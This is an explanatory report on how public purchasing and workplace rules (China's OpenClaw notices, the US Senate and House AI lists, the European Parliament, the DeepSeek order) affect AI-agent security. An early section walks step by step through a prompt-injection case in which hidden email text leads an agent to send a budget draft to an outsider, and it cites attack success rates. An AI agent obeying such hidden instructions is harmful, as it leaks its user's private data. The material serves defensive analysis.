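# Government purchasing and workplace rules as means of improving the security of AI agents

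## Security risks of AI agents and the rules a public buyer can set

Governments buy a great deal of software, and as employers they decide what their staff may run on official computers. In 2025 and 2026, public bodies in several countries applied both powers to artificial intelligence by banning particular tools, listing permitted ones, setting security requirements and writing conditions into purchasing contracts. Such rules are meant to protect the public body that adopts them, but they may also push the vendor (the company or project that makes or supplies the tool) to build a more secure product. These two effects are easy to confuse, and the difference matters most for AI agents.

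### Why an agent is harder to secure than a chatbot

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as reading files, sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. It is built on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, or fragment of text. A chatbot is built on the same kind of model, but its output is text for a person to read. Some of an agent's output consists of commands to search a folder, open a page or send a message, which the surrounding software carries out. Krebs on Security (2026) described OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Chinese authorities have warned state bodies about, as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including the inbox, calendar and chat apps.

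That access makes the product useful, but it also creates a security risk. An agent usually works under its user's account, so it can open whatever the user can open. It reads material written by strangers, because much of what people want it to handle is incoming mail and web pages. It can also send information out. Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any agent with all three of these features (private data, untrusted content and outside communication) gives an attacker an easy way to steal the data. A plain chatbot lacks at least one of them, because it sees only what its user pastes into it and cannot send anything out.

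Prompt injection exploits the combination. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In jailbreaking, users themselves get a model to produce something its vendor forbids. This mostly embarrasses the vendor, whereas prompt injection harms the user or the user's employer, which is much more serious for a ministry.

### One email, step by step

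Suppose an official in a finance ministry connects an agent to her mailbox and the department's shared drive, and has it summarize her new messages each morning. An outsider sends her an email that looks like an ordinary conference invitation. Below the invitation, the sender has included instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the latest draft of the budget on the shared drive and send it to a certain address.

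The official never sees that paragraph, but the agent's software extracts all the text in the message and places it in the model's input along with her request. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, with no barrier between the official's words and the stranger's. If the attack works, the model next outputs a command to search the drive for the budget. The drive allows access because the request comes from the official's own account. The model then issues a second command, to send an email with the file attached, and the mail server treats this as an email from an authorized user. The agent then returns to its task and gives the official a summary of her email, including the conference invitation.

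The attacker did not steal a password or break into a server, and every access check worked correctly. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program with high privileges acts for someone who has none. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes nearly the same attack and adds that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because one email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes it.

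Removing any one of the three features would have prevented the budget from leaking. The agent could have had no access to the drive, or needed the official's approval to write to outside addresses. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, recommended safeguards of this sort, using ordinary software rules to limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He also passed on a principle from an online discussion that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger cannot search the ministry's drive, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. These restrictions also reduce what the agent can do for the official.

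### How far the problem remains unsolved

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it does not run data as commands. David C argued that no equivalent repair exists for language models, because they only predict the next token and have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He therefore expected that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated, and advised organizations to treat it as a standing risk. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. The argument applies to models as vendors build them today and does not rule out a future design that separates instructions from data.

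Security specialists held much the same view in mid-2026. Ariel Fogel of the software security project OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Bruce Schneier wrote that it is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

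Test results support both halves of Schneier's remark. The security firm Gray Swan maintains a collection of attacks that worked in public hacking competitions, and tests models against it. In the results that Anthropic published in September 2026, an attacker with fifteen tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against the best rival and between 24% and 53% against most other models. The comparison is a little rough because the rivals ran on their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. Even so, the gap is large enough for a buyer to choose between vendors on security.

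TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat. When the malicious instructions were in content that an agent was processing, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio between these rates is only a rough comparison of chatbots and agents, but the higher rate for agents is what one would expect.

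Low success rates for a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Schneier's July post put the attack success rate against Anthropic's Opus 5 at 2.0% after fifteen tries on the Gray Swan test. By September, the same model's rate was 4.8% on a version of the test with more scenarios and attacks and some changed conditions. Attackers who adapt succeed far more often. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker, trained it on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's additional filters, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts, cut that to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

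Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, where attackers do not know the target system and repeated failures may give them away. It also found that all the successful attacks went through an older model, to which its safety filters had diverted many of the requests, and that none succeeded on requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. This offers a ministry little reassurance, because the product it buys includes the diversion of requests to the older model.

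The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards stopped every attack in 110 scenarios. But Anthropic had developed the September attacks against an earlier model, so the result is weaker evidence of how Fable 5.1 would resist an attacker who studies it directly. Attackers can also target many people at once. On a single try, the Gray Swan attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 about once in a thousand times. If that rate held for real mail, an attacker who wrote to ten thousand officials could expect around ten successes.

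A public buyer cannot obtain an agent that is immune to prompt injection by any rule, because nobody sells one. A rule can still require good safeguards, since vendors differ widely and their safeguards make a measurable difference. The agency has to provide the rest of the protection by limiting what an agent can access. The joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May, advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Agencies are not required to follow this guidance.

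### Four instruments

A government that wants to go beyond advice can use a ban, an approved list, a security baseline or a contract clause. A ban forbids a named tool or a class of tools, and it takes one of two legal forms. A workplace-use rule is an employer's rule on which tools staff may use on its devices and accounts or with its data. An exclusion order is a legal order that bars agencies from buying a named supplier's products, often together with a removal order that makes them take out those they already have. The table shows the usual pattern for each instrument, though the details vary by country.

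| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, as a workplace-use rule | The agency's management or IT security office, or a central office for all agencies | Staff | Removal of the tool, loss of access, discipline |
| Ban, as an exclusion or removal order | A legislature, or an official acting under a law | Agencies and their purchasing officers, sometimes contractors too | Cancellation of the purchase or removal of the product; a contractor may lose its contract |
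| Approved list | The office that runs the institution's computer systems | Staff | The same as under a workplace ban |
| Security baseline | A central standards or cyber security body writes it; a designated official applies it to each system | The agency that runs the system and, indirectly, vendors that want its business | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of permission to operate |
| Contract clause | The purchasing agency or a central purchasing office | The vendor that signs, and often its subcontractors | A demand for correction, withheld payment, termination or damages |

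An approved list names the permitted tools and forbids everything else by default. In practice, it differs from a ban mainly in that new agents stay forbidden until somebody examines and approves them, whereas a ban allows them until somebody notices and forbids them. The difference is considerable because new agents appear so quickly.

A security baseline is a fixed set of security controls that a system must meet before or during official use. An official who finds that a system meets the baseline grants an authorization, which permits the system to handle government data. The official may rely on independent testing or only on an attestation, a signed statement by the vendor that it follows certain security practices. An attestation takes little effort to produce, and its value depends on whether anyone checks it.

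The contract clause is the only one of the four that gives the vendor a legal duty to the government. It might require the vendor to report security incidents within a set number of days or to keep certain safeguards switched on. Many AI products reach government through a reseller or inside a larger system, so the clause may include a flow-down, a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. Without a flow-down, the company that builds the agent may have made no commitment to the government.

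### Protecting the agency and changing the product

If the finance ministry in the earlier example discovers the theft and bans the agent, its IT office removes the agent from every official machine. Only people then read the next email with a hidden paragraph, and they cannot see white text on a white page, so the budget is not stolen. The ban protects the ministry, at least as long as staff do not forward their work to a private laptop and run the agent there.

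The vendor has not changed the agent's code, so the same email will work against a hospital that runs the same version. The vendor may have lost the ministry's subscription, unless the agent is a free open-source project.

An agency can remain exposed even when each vendor has carefully secured its own product. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, and found that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Those fixes don't protect an agency whose staff connect tools from several sources and so recreate the dangerous combination themselves.

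When a purchasing rule changes a product, it may also improve security for customers other than the government. This spillover happens when a vendor adds a safeguard for a ministry and then ships it to everyone. But the vendor may instead build a separate government edition and leave the ordinary one unchanged, in which case a hospital using the ordinary edition gains nothing.

The alternative to purchasing and workplace rules is regulation, which imposes legal duties on a vendor whether or not it sells to government. A legislature creates the duties, a regulator usually enforces them, and a breach can bring fines or an order to withdraw the product. A vendor can avoid a purchasing rule by giving up government sales, but it can avoid regulation only by leaving the market the law covers. Purchasing rules are faster, since a ministry can ban an agent in an afternoon while a law may take years.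 Whether either changes the product depends on how much the change would cost the vendor and how much revenue is at stake.

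## China's notices against installing OpenClaw on state computers

In early March 2026, Chinese government agencies, state-owned companies and large state banks warned their staff against installing OpenClaw on office computers. These were workplace rules about a free program, so the state bodies had no payment to withhold from its developers.

### How OpenClaw runs on a computer

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw in November 2025 under an open-source license, which lets anyone run, copy and change the code for free. He joined OpenAI in February 2026 and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Chinese users call the program "the lobster", after its mascot.

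OpenClaw works with a language model that the user chooses. *基础入门*, an introductory text from Tsinghua University Press, describes the program's core as a gateway, a process that runs continuously on the user's machine. The gateway receives the user's messages from a chat app such as WeChat or Telegram and passes them to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. If the model's reply calls for a tool, the gateway runs it. The tools can change files, run system commands, control a browser or start a task at a set time with nobody watching. Users can also add "skills", which are plugins for particular tasks, from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

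OpenClaw needs much the same access to a computer as its owner has. A safety notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, listed the permissions: running system commands, reading local files and system settings, calling outside services and installing extensions. Older versions also accepted connections from any network by default, and the university cited monitoring data that showed more than 340,000 installations open to the public internet. A notice from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, added that the gateway did not ask for a password by default and kept the access keys for paid AI services in an unencrypted file. Anyone who found an exposed installation without a password could give the agent orders directly, without needing prompt injection.

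### What the notices required

The public knows of these internal notices only through people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg broke the story on 11 March, and ThePrint republished it as *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). The stricter notices barred certain employees of state banks and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices allowed the program with prior approval. Several recipients also had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that someone could check the machine and perhaps remove the software. One person said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

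One of Reuters's two sources said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other worked at a government agency that had advised staff against the program but had not banned it. Reuters could not establish how widely the ban applied.

The ban reported in headlines was therefore a mixture of prohibitions, approval rules and advice. Agencies that enforced a prohibition stopped OpenClaw from accessing their files. The reporting duty was probably the most useful part, because an IT office cannot remove a program it does not know about. The gain at banks may have been small, because their internal networks already strictly restricted such tools, according to banking staff cited in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026). The press reports give no count of installations found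 or removed.

### The official advice

Public advice issued the same week assumed that many people would keep using OpenClaw. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that prompt injection through web pages could make the agent leak a user's keys, that it might delete important emails through a misunderstanding, and that some plugins were malicious. A day later the industry ministry's national vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" that it had drawn up with agent vendors and security companies. The table condenses the English translation by GMT8 Press.

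| Do | Don't |
|---|---|
| Install the latest official version, and check that each update has taken effect | Use copies from third-party sites or old versions |
| Check regularly whether the agent is reachable from the internet; if it must be, use encrypted connections and strong authentication | Expose the agent to the open internet |
| Grant the fewest permissions the task needs, and require confirmation before it deletes files, sends data or changes settings | Install it from an administrator account |
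| Read a skill's code before installing it | Use skills that ask for a ZIP download, a shell script or a password |
| Use browser isolation and web filters; disconnect and reset passwords after suspicious behavior | Visit unknown sites, click strange links or read untrusted documents |
| Patch regularly, follow security alerts and run antivirus software | Switch off detailed logs |

The database's advice for offices was also to use a separate network segment and ban unapproved OpenClaw agents from the internal network, much like the advice in the milder notices. For financial trading, the advice was to have human review and an emergency cut-off.

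Most of these measures limit what the agent can reach. The fifth is hard to comply with because an assistant that handles incoming mail cannot avoid untrusted documents.

Several outlets, including Tom's Hardware in *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, reported a separate warning from the central bank. *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the bank called for the "active, prudent, safe and orderly" advancement of AI in finance at a conference on 11 March. This wording applies to all kinds of AI and does not prohibit any of them.

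On 15 March, the National Internet Finance Association, an industry body backed by the central bank, advised financial institutions to keep OpenClaw off devices that handle customer information, fund transfers, risk reviews or transactions (Zhou, 2026, *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector*). It also urged consumers to take "extreme caution" on devices they use for banking, payments or trading.

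Du (2026), in *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector*, gives the association's reasons. Attackers could combine known flaws with prompt injection to steal banking passwords. The agent could also move money by mistake, and there is no clear rule on who would be liable. Even in normal use, OpenClaw keeps a lasting record of its work and may send loan papers or credit records to the outside company that runs the model.

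### Subsidies for the same software

Meanwhile, local governments were offering money to companies that built on OpenClaw. Liao and Chen reported that Hefei's high-tech zone offered up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in vouchers for computing power, and that Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects. Tom's Hardware reported a Longgang figure of 2 million yuan for app development, which may be a different item in the same draft policy. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* also reports offers of free housing and rent-free offices in districts of Shenzhen and Wuxi.

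Some public bodies used OpenClaw themselves. Futian, another Shenzhen district, had used it to build an agent for civil servants, and Reuters could not tell whether the notices would end such projects. On the day the vulnerability database published its advice, the National Supercomputing Internet, a computing platform, offered each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

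A government can reasonably keep an agent away from state files while paying start-ups to experiment with it. But none of these reports mentions a security condition on the subsidies. Such a condition would have given officials leverage over developers that the notices didn't, because developers would have had to meet it to get the money.

### Fixes before and after the notices

OpenClaw's developers were fixing flaws quickly well before March. They had fixed more than 60 by version 2026.2.14, according to BeyondMachines' *Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities Resolved in AI Assistant OpenClaw*. Version numbers in this period followed the calendar, so 2026.2.14 came out around 14 February. The timeline below also draws on AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026), the vulnerability databases GCVE (2026) and vuln.today, and the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux-based operating system.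 It dates fixes by their version numbers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | First entry for OpenClaw in the international CVE list of software flaws | AKAOMA |
| Early February | The Chinese vulnerability database warns about badly configured installations | The Online Citizen |
| 12 February | Fix for a weakness in the check on access tokens | GCVE |
| 21 February | Fix for a flaw that let a local attacker run code through environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts | vuln.today |
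| 22 February | Fix for a way around the list of permitted commands | GCVE |
| Late February | The Chinese AI company MiniMax launches MaxClaw, an agent based on OpenClaw | ThePrint |
| Days before 11 March | State bodies receive the internal notices | ThePrint |
| 10 March | CNCERT issues its alert | Liao and Chen |
| 10 March | Tencent launches a set of OpenClaw products | Caixin |
| 11 March | The vulnerability database publishes its advice; Huawei is testing its own version | Caixin |
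| 28 March | Fix for a way around a permission check | GCVE |
| 31 March | Fix for a flaw that gave users administrator rights | GCVE |
| 31 March | Fix for a second flaw in the handling of environment variables | GCVE |
| 22 May | Fix for a flaw that let untrusted plugins load | NixOS |
| 6 June | Fix for a permission flaw present since version 2026.3.22 | NixOS |

No fix on this list can be traced to the notices. The developers were fixing the same kinds of flaw before and after the notices, and one of the later flaws appeared in a version released after them. Reports of flaws continued, and Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *SB2026050124* (2026) listed 31 on 1 May. A rising count is weak evidence of worsening security, because a popular program attracts more people who look for flaws. The Chinese warnings may have added to that attention.

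The default settings are a better test, since CNCERT had complained about them in March. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, still left the sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, off by default, and it stored passwords and keys unencrypted.

Chinese vendors had also started on their own versions before the notices went out. MiniMax released MaxClaw in February. Tencent had at least four products, which it is unlikely to have built in the few days after the notices. ThePrint describes the Chinese versions as offering simple, one-click adoption, a selling point that concerns convenience more than security.

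The agents that banks built themselves are the most plausible effect of the notices. Agricultural Bank of China revealed ABCClaw in March, and by mid-April Postal Savings Bank of China had announced PSBC-Claw, with controls on data access, on the skills the agent may use and on its output. Jiang links these controls to the financial sector's strict requirements for compliance and minimal permissions. The notices may have sped up the work, but the account does not show that they started it. Postal Savings Bank also built its agent on a separate open-source framework, openJiuwen, so its safeguards do not automatically protect OpenClaw users.

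More restricted variants also appeared elsewhere. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency mentions NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw and advises organizations to verify such variants before relying on them.

### What a ban can do to an open-source project

OpenClaw's developers had no state subscriptions to win back by fixing the software. The reports of the notices also don't mention any fix that would have lifted the restrictions, so even a developer who wanted to satisfy the Chinese government had no target to meet.

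A ban can still affect such a project indirectly, because it may frighten off private users. The Online Citizen described sellers on a Chinese resale site who charged about 299 yuan to uninstall the program. With fewer users, fewer people might report bugs or contribute fixes, which would make the code less secure.

Companies that build on OpenClaw's code have money at stake. After Bloomberg's report, Tencent's shares lost much of that day's gain, and MiniMax's went from a gain to more than 1% below the previous close. This gives such companies a reason to develop an edition that state bodies would approve. OpenClaw's license lets them keep their improvements to themselves, so ordinary users benefit only if the companies choose to contribute those improvements to the shared code.

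### Chinese rules on agents after March

Most of the later guidance was for people who deploy agents. On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association advised ordinary users to keep OpenClaw off their daily office computers, and also advised cloud providers to assess and harden the servers on which customers run it, according to GMT8 Press (2026). At the end of March TC260, China's cybersecurity standards body, published a draft guide that covered "shadow agents", which employees install without approval. The draft excluded commercial systems, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). The final version of 1 July gives individuals and organizations guidance on assessing, running and retiring agents securely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

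Other measures dealt with the agents themselves. In June China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each one a digital identity, as Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. In November a state research institute, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and other organizations signed a voluntary convention that includes better security defenses among its eight aims, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Meanwhile, the government kept promoting agents for public work. On 2 December the housing ministry and other authorities issued guidelines that support using agents to help run cities, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026).

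The measure most likely to change a product is a policy document that three central authorities issued on 8 May. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to impose filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For office work, the document relies mainly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. A recall would force a vendor to act on a flaw, which the March notices could not do. Regulators still have to decide which uses will face these duties and what the tests will require.

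## The US Senate's approved list, which admits chatbots and excludes agents

The US Senate keeps a list of AI tools that its staff may use. In March 2026 the chief information officer of the Senate Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's computers and security, approved three chat tools for work with Senate data. They were still the only approved tools in late September.

404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the announcement. Every Senate employee could use Microsoft Copilot Chat for free immediately, and could also have one free license for either ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI's edition for organizations) or Google's Gemini Chat. The suggested uses were routine office work, such as drafting documents, summarizing information and preparing talking points.

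NPR reported on the exclusion of agents in September. According to the summary in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026), Senate policy bars tools that can independently access internal drives, shared folders, email or Microsoft Teams chats. The Senate has either not authorized Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, or is still evaluating it.

Whether the Senate has a written rule against agents is unclear. The wording that Chen attributes to Senate rules closely matches a note in the March memo, but that note only describes how Copilot Chat works, and the memo contains no general prohibition. The Senate's unpublished AI policy may prohibit agents, or they may be barred only because none is on the approved list. Staff cannot use agents in either case, but the difference matters more to vendors because the Senate would have to change a written prohibition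 before it could approve any agent.

### Who decides, and on what criteria

The Senate has relaxed its rules in stages. In 2023 it allowed ChatGPT and Google's and Microsoft's chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. An October 2025 framework created one approval tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data. The three tools approved in March were the first approved for official Senate data.

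These details come from Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology and has reviewed internal documents of both chambers. She told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes its list of approved tools or its requirements for approval. The Sergeant at Arms did not answer FedScoop's questions about the approval process.

Copilot Chat is the only tool for which the memo gives any reasons for approval: it runs in Microsoft's government cloud, meets federal and Senate cybersecurity requirements, and keeps data under the same controls as other Senate data. Microsoft's main AI services also hold authorizations under FedRAMP, the federal program for checking cloud services, according to the company's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025).

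Senators and committee chairs can add stricter rules for their own staff, as The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* explains. Some members of Congress have banned AI from their offices altogether, Wilson said in an interview with Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*

### A line based on access

The table compares the Senate's list with that of the House of Representatives, as Wilson and the press have described them.

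| Tool | Can it search the user's mail and files? | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | No | Approved | Approved |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Not among the tools approved in March | Up to 6,000 licenses |
| ChatGPT | Depends on the edition and settings | Enterprise edition approved | Approved |
| Gemini | Depends on the edition and settings | Gemini Chat approved | Approved |
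| Claude, as a chatbot | Depends on the edition and settings | Not approved | Approved |

The two Microsoft products are the best evidence that the Senate decides which AI products to approve based on what they can access. Both run in Microsoft's government cloud, so the company's security record cannot explain why only Copilot Chat is on the list. Claude Code's exclusion is weaker evidence, because the Senate has not approved Anthropic's ordinary chatbot either.

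Limiting an AI tool's access is a sound way to protect the Senate because the protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. Suppose the finance official from the earlier example had only Copilot Chat. She would have to paste the conference invitation into it herself, and the hidden paragraph might come along with the visible text. The model might then write a misleading summary, but it could not search the shared drive for the budget or email it to anyone. The drawback is that staff must find and paste in every document themselves.

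For the same reason, the rule gives vendors little incentive to make their agents more resistant. It would exclude even an agent built on the most resistant model if that agent could open a shared folder by itself.

A vendor could get onto the list by removing that access, but its product would then be a chatbot, not an agent. To sell an agent, it would have to persuade the chief information officer to accept some access under safeguards. It might confine the agent to one folder, require a person's approval before anything leaves the Senate, and log the agent's actions separately from the user's. The Senate is evaluating some excluded tools, which suggests that approval is possible. But there are no public criteria, so vendors can only guess which safeguards would be enough.

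The Senate also has to watch how tools change after it approves them. Microsoft brought Copilot Chat to its government cloud in June 2025 without any agent functions and promised news of them later (Microsoft, 2025). In August, the company announced a tool for building agents in the same cloud (Carlson, 2025, *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*). An approval that names only the product could therefore cover functions that nobody examined, unless administrators keep them switched off.

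Chen reports that Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, objected that lawmakers often write rules for technology they have never used. On the day of NPR's report, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal department could set safety rules. On security, Chen replies that autonomous access to sensitive legislative systems carries risks that chat tools do not.

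Both points have merit and conflict less than they seem to. A legislator can learn a good deal about agents by watching one work through published bills on a separate computer with no connection to Senate mail. The Senate could allow such trials without changing its limits on access, though it is unclear whether its unpublished policy already allows them.

### The House and Microsoft Copilot

The House began by banning the commercial version of Copilot. On 29 March 2024 its Chief Administrative Officer, Catherine Szpindor, told offices that her staff would remove it from all House Windows devices and block it. The House's cybersecurity office had found a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

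Szpindor's office said at once that it would evaluate the government version of Copilot when Microsoft released it. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) reported that she told staff about the planned review on 3 April. Microsoft therefore knew how it might get Copilot back into the House, but the reports of the Chinese notices mention no fix that would have allowed OpenClaw to return.

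Microsoft released the government edition of Microsoft 365 Copilot on 13 December 2024. Narloch (2024), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*, described two main safeguards. The assistant ran inside the customer's part of the government cloud, under the security and privacy commitments that already applied there. Microsoft also switched web search off by default to keep sensitive government information inside that cloud. The assistant could still use everything the user could open in Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents.

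Microsoft had planned this work before the House ban. When Axios reported the ban, Microsoft replied that it had already announced a roadmap of tools for government users, who have stricter security requirements. The ban may have added some pressure, but the requirements of government customers as a group better explain the changes. Microsoft also put the changes in a separate government edition, so customers of the commercial edition did not get them.

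In September 2025 the House announced a one-year pilot with up to 6,000 licenses. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025), the chatbot could connect to a user's email and OneDrive files and came with "heightened legal and data protections". Neither Axios nor FedScoop names the edition, but those protections and the promised review suggest it was the government edition.

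Meanwhile, the House was working on its own rules. Between July and September 2024 the Committee on House Administration (2024) approved an AI policy with a framework for reviewing new tools. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) describes a review of more than two years, in which dozens of offices tested ChatGPT. The eighteen months between the ban and the pilot therefore reflect the House's preparations as well as Microsoft's.

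The House allowed its assistant access that the Senate had not approved for its own staff by March 2026. The assistant can read both email from strangers and private files, so the main protection against data theft is to keep web search off and have a person send every message. The House therefore depends more than the Senate on the assistant's settings and on Microsoft's design.

License fees alone probably give neither chamber much leverage. Several vendors were offering their AI services to federal agencies for a dollar, and the House was discussing that price with Microsoft. A vendor charging so little presumably cares more about later sales and having legislators as users.

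### The European Parliament's switch-off

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and their staff. Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes an internal email about the decision. Some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself. The Parliament's technical staff considered it safer to keep the features off until they had finished assessing how much data the providers received.

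The Parliament would not tell Politico which features it had disabled. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) mentions writing assistants, and Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* adds virtual assistants. A device maker could answer the complaint by processing the data on the device or by showing exactly what leaves it. This gives device makers a clearer goal than the Senate has given agent vendors.

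The measure did not affect most third-party apps, according to Digital Watch. It stopped a tablet from sending out a draft law in the background, but a member could still paste the draft into a public chatbot.

To discourage that, the Parliament has built its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub. Users choose a model based on the task's sensitivity, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. Meta's Llama, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-OSS run inside the Parliament's systems, while ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet run outside them. TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop* reports that staff may not enter sensitive information into AI tools and must label material made with them. Running a model in-house keeps documents away from its vendor without requiring the vendor to change anything.

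### Staff who use other tools

An approved list protects an institution only if staff follow it, but most of the congressional staff interviewed for a Washington Post investigation said they did not know the rules. The investigation, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), is the best evidence on this point and draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members. A former senior House staffer described a "free-for-all" in an office that subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude.

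Some of this use is within the rules. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's answer, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment. The House has approved Claude, and its rules did not forbid using it for a summary. But Luna also said that many staff use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which is not among the tools the investigation lists as approved for either chamber.

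Another Republican aide had exported his phone contacts and years of text messages into a personal Claude account. Claude turned them into a database of every reporter he had dealt with and updated it with each new conversation. He also used Claude to run his office's communications budget. It is unclear from the investigation whether he worked in the Senate, where Claude is not approved in any form, or in the House, where it is approved. The aide was unsure what the rules allowed.

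His database shows that a rule about internal drives can do little once the data is on a private phone. It combined confidential conversations with messages written by outsiders, and the Senate's technical controls would not have stopped him from building it. A ban on agents may even encourage such arrangements if the approved tools are much less useful.

Nobody has published a count of staff who use unapproved tools, and many staff use no AI tools. Wilson still meets many who have never opened ChatGPT, and about half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licenses were in use by August 2026. She also told Tews that the chambers' technology offices had provided little training, which may explain some of the confusion.

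Enforcement relies largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. House staff who break the rules can in theory lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs or even go to prison. Nobody the reporters asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone. Senator Elissa Slotkin has gone further in her own office, where staff must take AI training, may not upload constituents' personal information, and face unannounced spot checks.

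## The order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to remove any they already had. The order became public only on 19 October, a day before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

DeepSeek makes language models and runs its own chatbot. It also publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the models and run them. Some agents, including OpenClaw, let users choose which model the agent uses, and other companies can build DeepSeek's models into products under their own names.

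### From referral to order

The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Act to a 2017 DHS directive that barred agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, through which several agencies jointly assess suppliers.

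A case begins when a federal agency or someone outside government refers a supplier or product to the council. The council reviews public and non-public information to decide whether there is a national security risk, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). It can then recommend exclusion or removal. The supplier has 30 days to respond.

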